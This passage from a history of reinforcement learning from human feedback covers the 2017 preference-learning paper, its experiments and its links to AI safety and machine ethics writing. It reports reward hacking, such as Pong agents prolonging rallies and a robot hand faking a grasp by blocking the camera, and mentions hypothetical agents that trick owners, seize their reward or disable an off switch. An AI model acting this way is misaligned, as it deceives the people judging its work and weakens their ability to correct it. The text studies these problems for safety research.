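Without the allowance, one wrong answer on the last pair would count as much as about eight on pairs with a difference of 1, and fitting the model to that answer would distort its other predictions.

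The comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. If the model added 7 to the reward for every step, both sums would rise by the same amount and its predictions would stay the same. IRL had a similar problem in the three-square corridor, where a reward of 7 on every square fitted the robot's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to average zero and rescale them to a fixed spread before the agent learns from them.

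### Choosing which clips to show

Christiano and colleagues train three reward models instead of one. Each learns from a different random sample of the answers, and the agent's reward is the average of their predictions. The program holds back about 37% of the answers from each model to check that the model has not just memorised the rest.

The program also uses the three models to choose its questions. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows the person those on which the models' predictions differ most. If the models give clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the person's answer will contradict either the first model or the third. The program is unlikely to ask about a pair if all three models give clip 1 a 50% chance, even though none of them can predict the answer.

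Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which their reward predictors disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They would have preferred to choose pairs by estimating how useful each answer would be, as Akrour and colleagues had done in *APRIL*, but left that to future work.

They chose the clip length by experiment. The reward model learned much less from a single frame than from a clip, and people needed some time just to understand what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time needed to judge a clip grew linearly with its length. They tried to pick the shortest length in that range.

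"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" also tested whether reward models learned better from comparisons between clips or from exact scores for each clip. Comparisons worked much better in the simulated robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The paper used comparisons mainly because people find it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

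### Simulated robots and Atari games

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. Christiano and colleagues hid it from the agent and used it to measure how well the agent did. They compared training on human answers, on synthetic answers from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself.

In many simulations a run ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn from the ending that falling matters. To keep the reward hidden, Christiano and colleagues removed such endings, and each task continued without a visible break. Knox and Stone had made a similar change for a different reason, to stop agents from avoiding the goal so they could keep collecting praise. Christiano and colleagues also blacked out the score in the Atari games.

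Paid contractors made most of the comparisons, following instructions rather than their own tastes. The instructions asked them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and explained what counted as better. They were to judge Hopper, a one-legged robot, first by its movement to the right and then, in close cases, by the height of its centre. In the submarine game Seaquest, picking up divers was good and getting hit by a torpedo was very bad. Contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging clips from it.

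The "human preferences" in the 2017 experiments were mostly the researchers' own goals, as the contractors understood them. When Isbell and colleagues had many users train Cobot, they had to decide whose approval counted. In the Atari experiments, different contractors sometimes judged the same agent, but all were supposed to apply the same standard. Christiano and colleagues mention inconsistency between contractors only as a possible reason why human answers worked less well than synthetic ones.

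Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better on average than agents that received the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may be easier to follow because it gives some credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers clearly beat synthetic ones. The contractors who made the comparisons had been told to favour clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

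These results come from a single run of each robot task with human feedback, while those for the other conditions are averages of five runs. An author gave the feedback for two of the tasks because time was short.

For seven Atari games, contractors made 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider and Pong | Matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
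| Seaquest | Came near that level with synthetic comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Came near that level with synthetic comparisons; never got past the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Improved a good deal with synthetic comparisons, but never reached that level |
| Enduro | Beat the standard algorithm with human comparisons |

In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes other cars, which is the aim of the game. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could learn from partial progress. In Qbert, short clips can be hard to judge. In most games, a human answer was somewhat less useful than a synthetic one.

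In their DeepMind post *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called the Enduro result superhuman and acknowledged that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports a better result for Breakout, where synthetic feedback brought the score to 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

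### Teaching a backflip

The method is most useful when no reward function exists. To test this, the researchers themselves taught agents three new behaviours. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. After about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the scenery confused it.

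OpenAI's researchers also tried the usual approach to the backflip, spending two hours writing a reward function by hand. It multiplied the speed of Hopper's backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height and some of its other movements. Hopper learned to flip with this reward, but less elegantly than with human feedback. This was an informal comparison of one behaviour by people with an interest in the result, but it illustrates the practical appeal of human feedback. Most people can recognise a good backflip but would struggle to describe one in terms of joint angles and speeds.

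### Endless rallies and a fake grasp

A reward model can be trusted only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training some reward models only on comparisons from the start of the agent's training. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the model's rewards for them were guesses. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

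Leike and colleagues explain this as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its reward function without doing what people wanted. If the model overestimates the reward for an unfamiliar behaviour, the agent will seek out that behaviour. New comparisons correct the model because people see the behaviour and reject it. Christiano and colleagues therefore concluded that people should give feedback throughout training.

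But human evaluators can also be mistaken. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. More comparisons would not have helped, since the evaluators approved of what they saw. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They said the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. This limitation concerns whether people can tell what an agent is doing, which is separate from whether they ought to want it.

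### What it cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent took one day on a rented machine that cost about $700 a month, or about $25 in computing. Five thousand human comparisons took about five hours, or about $36 of labor at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons would soon bring little further benefit, since computing already cost nearly as much as the human labor.

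The estimate leaves out the researchers' own time and the cost of managing contractors, but it still supports their main claim that a reward model makes human feedback affordable for deep reinforcement learning. The agent took 50 million steps, and the 5,500 pairs of clips contained 275,000 of them, or about half of one percent. To reward every step directly, people would have had to watch all 50 million. Christiano and colleagues put the reduction in human effort at roughly a factor of a thousand.

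### The predecessors they named

Christiano and colleagues credited the basic idea to earlier work. They wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed Wilson and colleagues. The 2017 paper's contribution was to make the approach work at a much larger scale.

Akrour's score was a weighted sum of features, which would not be enough for a game that the agent sees as pixels. Christiano and colleagues replaced it with a deep network. They also showed people short clips instead of whole runs. As a result, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour, with less than ten times as much human effort. Wilson and colleagues had also used short clips, but a program acted as the expert who compared them, and both clips could start from the same situation. Starting both clips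 from the same situation is often impossible in a complex environment, so Christiano's contractors usually compared clips with different starting situations.

The 2017 paper also explains why older methods were inadequate. IRL needs a demonstration, and a person cannot easily demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and is very unlike a human one. The COACH algorithm learns only while a person is giving feedback, which would take too long for an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice. TAMER was closer to the paper's method, since it also fits a model to human feedback. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues named three differences: TAMER learns from ratings instead of comparisons, its trainer watches the agent live, and researchers had used it only for tasks that an agent can learn much faster.

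Christiano and colleagues credit the probability formula only to the work in statistics, psychology and chess ratings. They do not cite Ziebart's similar formula from inverse reinforcement learning.

### The 45 references

The June 2017 version of the paper has 45 references. Most clearly belong under one heading, but some could go under more than one.

| Subject | References |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, preferences or costly rewards | 18 |
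| Inverse reinforcement learning, imitation and related methods | 7 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 5 |
| Human preferences in design, art and simulated evolution | 4 |
| Statistics, psychology and chess ratings | 4 |
| Software and test environments | 4 |
| Risks from advanced AI | 3 |

None is a work of machine ethics. The same was true of TAMER and preference-based policy learning, but that work had mainly practical aims and gave little occasion to mention values. In their introduction, however, Christiano and colleagues connected the difficulty of writing reward functions with worries about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". They ended the paper with the hope that powerful systems could serve "complex human values".

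In the first of these passages, Christiano and colleagues cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an article by Stuart Russell in *Scientific American* (2016), and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which Amodei and Christiano had written with four others. All three are about what could go wrong with AI systems that pursue the wrong objective. Christiano and colleagues did not cite *Moral Machines* there, although it would have fitted the passage.

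One sentence with three citations does not prove that the authors were unaware of machine ethics. But Leike, Martic, Legg and others had more room a year later in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which set out a research programme based on reward models. They said they were building on the problem definitions of many earlier authors, and listed as examples eight works from 2015 to 2018, which they described as work on AI safety problems. The list includes Russell, Amodei and Christiano, but none of the founders of machine ethics.

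Christiano and colleagues remarked that their method "could also be seen" as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others in which a person and a robot work together to maximise the person's reward. Christiano's team probably did not derive the method from the framework, since the algorithm does not use it and they cut the remark from the conference version.

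The conference organisers listed the paper under keywords such as preference learning, game playing and robotics. None refers to safety or ethics, so a reader of the listing might have taken the paper for a purely technical one. But OpenAI's announcement began by calling the work a step towards safe AI, and in DeepMind's, Leike and colleagues introduced it as a product of the company's team for technical AI safety.

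### Authors and draft readers

Christiano came from theoretical computer science. Introducing him on the podcast AXRP, Filan (2021) said he had completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then gone to OpenAI to work on AI alignment. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what programs can learn and how much data they need, which is good preparation for reducing the amount of human feedback a program requires. Christiano was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he started thinking about AI in about 2010.

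The other authors included people with a long-standing interest in advanced AI. Legg had co-founded DeepMind and written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Leike's 2016 thesis was on the theory of very general reinforcement learning agents. Amodei had trained as a physicist and studied networks of nerve cells before turning to AI.

The paper's acknowledgements list nine people who read drafts, including some whose work the paper cites. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot were co-authors of a 2016 paper on inferring rewards from scores that people give to an agent's behaviour. Owain Evans had written with Leike and two others about agents that incur a penalty for finding out their reward. The other six readers were Jack Clark, Andrej Karpathy, Victoria Krakovna, Igor Mordatch, Laurent Orseau and Pedro Ortega. Allen, Wallach, the Andersons and Winfield are not among the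 readers.

Evans is the most plausible link to philosophy. He had earned his doctorate in MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy, with a thesis on computational models for inferring people's preferences. That subject is much closer to IRL than to how a machine should make moral decisions. He also read the paper as a draft, which is late to influence its method, and we can't tell from the acknowledgement what he suggested.

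John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, remembered the project as work on safety. Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, asked him in an interview how he got the idea of using RLHF for ChatGPT. He said that there had been papers on it for a while, but that the 2017 paper was the first to resemble current practice, and that Christiano had just joined OpenAI's safety team. A biography of Christiano by NIST, the US standards agency, describes RLHF as a foundational technique for AI safety.

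### Christiano's earlier posts

Christiano had outlined much of the method before the experiments began, in posts collected on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported the writing with a grant. Christiano used "AI control" to mean roughly what researchers now call alignment, getting AI systems to do what their users want.

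Christiano often wrote about the approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate most highly. TAMER chose its actions in much the same way. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano compared such agents with IRL, which he thought needed a lot more work before it could scale to very intelligent agents. He was not optimistic about finding the right way to infer goals any time soon. The 2017 system falls between the two because it learns from approval, but its agent optimizes for future rewards as well as immediate ones, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995.

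Another post, *Efficient feedback*, comes much closer to the 2017 method. Christiano's example is a program that answers questions. If developers train it to reproduce a database of human answers, it gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one. They could have people score its answers instead, but its answers change as it learns, so people would have to keep scoring. Christiano proposed training a second system, an evaluator, to predict the scores. Developers would use those predictions to train the program, with both systems learning in parallel.

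He also considered asking people to compare answers instead of score them. People's standards might rise as the program improved, which would make old scores misleading but leave old comparisons valid. He suggested asking people only about the most informative cases. All of these ideas appear in the 2017 paper, which applies them to Atari games and robots instead of questions.

*Reward engineering* states the proposal in one sentence: "train a learner to predict human judgments" and use its predictions instead of real feedback. Christiano took the title phrase from Daniel Dewey. He grouped the idea with three machine learning methods that replace a difficult objective with an easier one, including generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that another cannot distinguish from real data.

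Neither post mentions machine ethics. *Efficient feedback* cites a 2010 study of imitation learning by Ross and Bagnell, and relates the proposal to ordinary machine learning research on using labelled data efficiently. More surprisingly, neither post mentions Akrour, Wilson or TAMER. Blog posts often have few references, so Christiano may have known this work anyway. But he may also have reached the idea independently and found the earlier work later, in which case the paper's statement about Akrour's "basic approach" only acknowledges that Akrour came first.

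In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano argued that many promising ways of controlling AI need a lot of human involvement, and that the cost of this involvement was already holding up research. He later recalled that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train on such expensive human judgments. He wanted to show that it could work, as a first step towards more ambitious methods in which AI systems would help people judge other AI systems. He originally planned to use synthetic feedback, but Amodei persuaded him that using real people would make a more convincing demonstration.

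Christiano told Patel that RLHF is very simple compared to many things, and called it "a very natural thing to do". He thought someone would have done it eventually, and that his own work had mostly made it happen sooner.

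## Indirect routes through AI safety writing

When Christiano and colleagues mentioned the gap between people's values and the objectives of AI systems, they cited three works on the risks of AI and none on machine ethics. Ideas from machine ethics may still have reached them through those three works, or through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework to which they compared their method.

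### Bostrom and the value-loading problem

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants to give a very powerful AI a worthwhile final goal, such as promoting happiness. The programmer needs a utility function that gives every possible outcome a number reflecting how much happiness it contains. No programming language has a command for happiness, so someone would have to define it in terms a machine can process. Bostrom called this the value-loading problem. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom exaggerated it. *Superintelligence 20*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, quotes his complaint that Bostrom treats intelligence as more or less easy to achieve and an ethical point of view as really hard.

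One answer that Bostrom considers is to have the AI learn people's values from experience. *Superintelligence 21*, from the same reading group, explains how this differs from reinforcement learning. Suppose an owner calls some of the AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner may come to pursue the word itself, and would trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else it is pursuing, so tricking the owner would only make the evidence less reliable. One participant in the discussion was unconvinced, because both interpretations of the word fit the same training data and the data therefore can't make the machine choose the one its owner intended. The robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, in OpenAI's account of the 2017 experiments, is a small example of this problem.

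The reading group recommended Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) as the main AI safety paper on the subject. Dewey replaced the reinforcement learner's sum of rewards with an average over many possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability given what the agent has seen:

value of an action = Σ P(U | evidence) × U(outcome)

Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants tea and a 40% chance of coffee. The right drink is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. Making tea is then worth 6 points on average, and making coffee is worth 4. Asking first is worth 10 points minus a penalty for bothering the owner, so the robot asks unless the penalty is more than 4.

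The 2017 system averages the predictions of three reward models. Christiano and colleagues listed this among several adjustments that had helped in early experiments. The average looks like a very small version of Dewey's sum, but they did not cite Dewey.

*Superintelligence* gave preference-learning researchers a problem but no usable method. Reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) praised Bostrom for showing why naive solutions fail, but found that he had worked out none of the better ones in enough detail for anyone to implement them soon. Christiano also already knew the subject, since one of the proposals in the book is his. As *Superintelligence 21* summarises it, the AI would adopt whatever values a particular simulated person would report after thinking with the help of enormous computing power. Bostrom may have taken some of his framing from machine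 ethicists, but on this topic he also drew on Christiano.

### "Concrete Problems" and Christiano's own essay

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) aimed to move the discussion away from superintelligence and towards accidents that researchers could study in existing systems. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or switch off its own vision so that it no longer sees any mess.

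Amodei and colleagues' section on "scalable oversight" comes closest to RLHF. Ideally, a cleaning robot would aim for whatever would please a user who spent several hours inspecting its work. Nobody has time to inspect every training run like that, so the robot has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether it can see dirt on the floor. They proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of their attempts. Such an agent could train a model to predict the missing rewards, and could request the ones that would teach it most.

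"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested a sequence of experiments. Researchers could start with simple control tasks, giving the reward on a random 10% of attempts, and then move on to Atari games. After that, they could try a task with a more complex reward, perhaps robot locomotion, and have a person provide the rewards directly. A year later, Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors published results on Atari games and simulated robots. "Concrete Problems" is the only one of the three safety works they cited that contributed something like a method.

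The method did not come from machine ethics. Amodei and colleagues note that their discussion draws heavily on an informal essay by one of them, which appeared on Christiano's AI control blog. They cite "Active Reward Learning" (2014), a robotics paper by Christian Daniel and others, as an earlier study that used human feedback as the reward. Their 170 references include no work of machine ethics, and the two entries under Anderson are statistics papers from 1949 and 1950 by Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin. They also do not cite Akrour, Wilson or TAMER, which makes it more likely that Christiano had the idea before he knew of this earlier work.

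The paper on the list closest to machine ethics is "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" (1994), in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni urged AI researchers to formalise Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. None of the five problems Amodei and colleagues describe depends on it. They mention it in a short survey of related efforts and note that it deals mainly with classical planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions from an explicit description of the world.

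Amodei and colleagues also cite a 2012 article on utility functions by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard links the two literatures, but he had come to machine ethics as a critic, complaining that the 2005 symposium neglected the values that reinforce behaviour. In their acknowledgements, Amodei and colleagues thank Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, both moral philosophers by training, for discussions and comments. They were therefore in touch with people who knew ethics well, but they do not thank any of the founders of machine ethics.

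### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell wrote *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* for Scientific American in 2016, about two years after he connected inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with the dangers of AI. He opens his argument with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. Russell answers with three principles. The machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and it should start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them by observing people's choices.

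The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If it disables its off switch and acts, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner knows which case applies, the owner will stop it when the action is bad, and the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. A robot certain that its action was good would expect no benefit from leaving the switch alone.

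Russell traces the third principle to IRL. He doesn't mention machine ethics, although he comes close to its subject when he says that some people are plain evil and that robots should neither help nor imitate them. A robot would need some moral standard to recognise such people, and observing choices does not supply one. Russell does not discuss this problem. His article is a two-page magazine piece with no reference list, so it is weak evidence about what he had read, and another paper shows that he knew *Moral Machines*.

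### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), by Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley, expressed much the same idea mathematically. It described two flaws in using ordinary IRL to give robots the right objectives. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning may adopt the goal of having coffee itself, rather than the goal of the person having it. Second, IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but people who want to teach a robot will slow down, explain things and show it where the spare coffee is.

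They therefore described the situation as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number or list of numbers θ (theta) that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. At each step both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both do better if the robot learns θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without either being told to.

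In the main example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples.

| The human makes | Worth | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | Staples matter much more | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
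| One of each | 1.00 | Both matter about equally | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make far too many. The human gives up 0.02 in the first round to gain about 4 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best demonstration for teaching can therefore differ from the best way to do the task. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, a program playing the human taught the robot better with instructive demonstrations than with expert ones.

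None of the paper's 26 references is a work of machine ethics. Its related work covers inverse reinforcement learning, the mathematics of teaching, and the economics of how employers design incentives for staff. One of the economic sources is Steven Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975). On the moral side of the problem, the paper cites Bostrom and Wiener's article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". Wiener wrote four decades before Allen, Varner and Zinser, so concern about machines with the wrong purpose had a source independent of machine ethics.

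Even if machine ethics had influenced the game, that influence would have been unlikely to reach RLHF through it. The game specifies what an ideal pair of players would do, and calculating this quickly becomes unmanageable. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable, including one in which a human and a robot cook together. The human sometimes waits, because picking up an ingredient could mislead the robot about the recipe. But the paper, written a year after Christiano's Atari results, describes the problem as still far from solved in the real world.

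### A paper that does cite machine ethics

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) include "machine ethics" among the many research topics they list in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an influential safety paper that AI Magazine first published in 2015. Their example is a self-driving car that has to weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of expensive damage. They ask how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should involve the public in such questions, and whether there should be national standards.

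They cite *Moral Machines* in a different section, on ensuring that a system that meets its specification also behaves well. From Wallach and Allen, they take the point that a robot may need a faster approximation of an ethical theory if it cannot apply the theory itself quickly enough in an emergency. They add that computational models of ethical reasoning could help to show how serious this problem is, citing Peter Asaro and John Sullins, two philosophers who write about robot ethics. They also cite Winfield, Blum and Liu's 2014 ethical robot, among work on verifying that robots meet their specifications. Their list of projects on professional ethics includes the British principles of robotics from the 2010 workshop that Winfield attended.

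Russell and colleagues return to machine ethics when they discuss much more powerful systems, in the passage most relevant to the origins of RLHF. They warn that it may be impractical to write out people's preferences for many areas of life "in the style of near-future machine ethics". Writing a utility function that captured a whole body of law would be far beyond current abilities, and the function would still work badly, since legislators rely on people to interpret laws sensibly. Reinforcement learning also poses a problem, because a capable agent may seize control of its reward signal. They conclude that researchers should look for ways to let systems learn values while running, and suggest IRL as a candidate.

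Russell and colleagues thus treat machine ethics as the approach they expect to fail, and learning from people as the alternative. This describes only the top-down half of the field. The book by Wallach and Allen that they cite also discusses at length bottom-up machines that acquire moral competence through learning. A little later, Russell and colleagues suggest that some methods could take inspiration from the way humans acquire ethical values, which is close to what Wallach and Allen had proposed, but they cite nobody for it. Since they had already cited the book, the likeliest explanation is that they did not think of machine ethics as a source of ideas about learning.

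The table lists the works on machine ethics, or close to it, that these safety papers cite.

| Work cited | Cited by | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| *Moral Machines* | Russell and colleagues | A problem: ethical theories may take too long to compute |
| Asaro; Sullins | Russell and colleagues | An acknowledgement of research that might help with that problem |
| Winfield, Blum and Liu | Russell and colleagues | An acknowledgement, as an example of work on verifying robots |
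| British principles of robotics | Russell and colleagues | An acknowledgement of an earlier project |
| Weld and Etzioni | Russell and colleagues; Amodei and colleagues | A problem: how to make autonomous agents safe |

None of them supplied a method. A chain of citations nevertheless connects the 2017 paper to machine ethics. Christiano and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which cites the research priorities by Russell and colleagues, which cite Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*. But "Concrete Problems" mentions the research priorities only as another call for work on safety, with a briefer discussion of accidents than its own. It does not pass on whatever Russell and colleagues had taken from Wallach and Allen about computing time.

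Dewey is a more personal connection. He co-wrote the research priorities, Amodei and colleagues thanked him, and Christiano borrowed the phrase "reward engineering" from him. He could have told Christiano about *Moral Machines*. But "reward engineering" refers to designing reward signals, and Dewey's own proposal for learning values was based on decision theory.

### Mutual doubts

Writers on AI risk criticized machine ethics well before 2015. *Book review* (2009), a review of *Moral Machines* on the blog Bayesian Investor, described the book as a mostly accurate survey of other people's views, but said its authors lacked the insight to tell which ethical theories were right and so offered designers little useful advice. It also described them as complacent about AI that surpasses humans.

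In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) was sceptical about the Singularity, the predicted moment when machines suddenly overtake human intelligence, and objected that its enthusiasts assume intelligence is a kind of computation. He and Wallach wanted to make near-term robots sensitive to moral considerations, while safety writers worried about an AI so capable that a small mistake in its goals could be disastrous. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares starts from the safety writers' concern that a superintelligent machine will do what its makers programmed it to do, which may not be what they intended. He then asks how a system might learn what to value from labelled examples.

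### Meetings from 2015 onwards

The groups came into closer contact in 2015. Russell and colleagues drafted the research priorities with help from people at that year's conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", and Hibbard was among those who gave feedback. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on the document. AAAI also held a workshop on AI and ethics in 2015, which included a paper by Tegmark on friendly AI. Russell and Wallach attended some of the same meetings in this period.

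These indirect routes came too late to explain most of the ideas behind RLHF. Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2008, and Akrour and colleagues learned a score from rankings in 2011. Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents was in circulation by early February 2015, when *Superintelligence 21* quoted it at length. Only cooperative IRL and the 2017 paper came later. A conversation with Wallach could have affected how Russell presented cooperative IRL, but the paper cites Wiener and economics. Wallach has no visible connection to the 2017 paper.

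Wallach's later writing suggests that he did not regard value alignment as an extension of his own work. In a chapter called "Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue", Wallach and Vallor object that researchers on superintelligent AI favour concepts that are easy to compute with, such as utility functions and agents' preferences, but that have no ethical significance in themselves. They ask what is lost when engineers try to build moral machines without properly ethical concepts. Their objection is to the content of the research rather than its origins, but it would be an odd one to make about a method built on machine ethics.

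### The method reaches language models

RLHF became widely known through language models, and machine ethics could still have entered at that stage. Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, among them Christiano and Amodei, made the first large step in "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019). The training followed broadly the same steps as in 2017, but people picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two clips. The researchers also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

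reward = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for text y in response to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability of that text under the model in training, ρ(y | x) is its probability under the original model, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a text 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. The penalty keeps the writing fluent and steers the model away from strange texts that the reward model might score too highly. It was added for these technical reasons, and Natasha Jaques and colleagues had used a similar one in 2017 for programs that compose melodies.

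"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020), by Stiennon and others, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters judged whether a summary was accurate and covered the main points, which, like rating backflips, required little if any moral judgement.

### The ETHICS dataset

The clearest link between AI safety writing and ethics was ETHICS, a dataset that tests how language models judge short everyday scenarios. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, with sections on justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also worked on it.

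ETHICS tests whether a machine can apply moral concepts, as machine ethicists had long wanted. Its references include Aristotle, Bentham, Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* and Asimov's *I, Robot*, as well as the 2017 paper on human preferences. They have no entry under Allen or Anderson, whose names come first on several of the founding papers of machine ethics.

In the section on utilitarianism, a model reads two scenarios and learns to give the more pleasant one a higher score. It predicts the ranking from these scores with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for video clips. This work applies a technique familiar from preference learning to a question in ethics, so it doesn't show that machine ethics contributed to preference learning.

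Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic then used the dataset in research on RLHF. "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) tested when training a model on comparisons works better than having it imitate good examples. Comparisons worked clearly better when the data ranked several answers by quality, and made little difference when each answer was either right or wrong. ETHICS supplied some of the data of both kinds, alongside summaries and computer code, but the training method would have been the same without it.

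The stated purpose of the training did change. Christiano and colleagues had mentioned complex human values as a distant hope, but Askell and colleagues said that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty and harmlessness are moral terms, unlike a good backflip, which was one of the goals in the earlier paper. Askell is a philosopher who wrote her doctoral thesis on ethics, so philosophical ethics did reach RLHF through one of its researchers. By then, however, the algorithm was four years old, and her thesis was about how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people, which has little to do with machine ethics.

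OpenAI's "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues, kept the comparisons and the penalty. It was more explicit than the 2017 paper about whose preferences it used, namely those of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Ouyang and colleagues cited Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, on the question of whom an AI system should be aligned with.

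In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used much the same algorithm to train an assistant, in "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". Crowdworkers compared the assistant's answers, and the model earned reward for behaviour they approved of. The contractors of 2017 had worked from a list of what counted as good play in each game. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so the crowdworkers were making moral judgements of their own. In 2005 Wallach had described a machine trained in roughly this way, but Bai and colleagues arrived at the method by applying an existing algorithm to a new kind of question.

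## Machine ethics systems that learned from people, and what they took from reinforcement learning

In the summer of 2006, a year after Wallach described a machine that would earn rewards for praiseworthy behaviour, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published articles on two programs that learned from people's moral judgments. One learned which of two actions ethicists preferred, and the other learned to tell permissible killings from impermissible ones. Both articles appeared five years before preference-based policy learning and eleven years before the 2017 paper. If any method in preference learning came from machine ethics, it most likely came from one of these programs.

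### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

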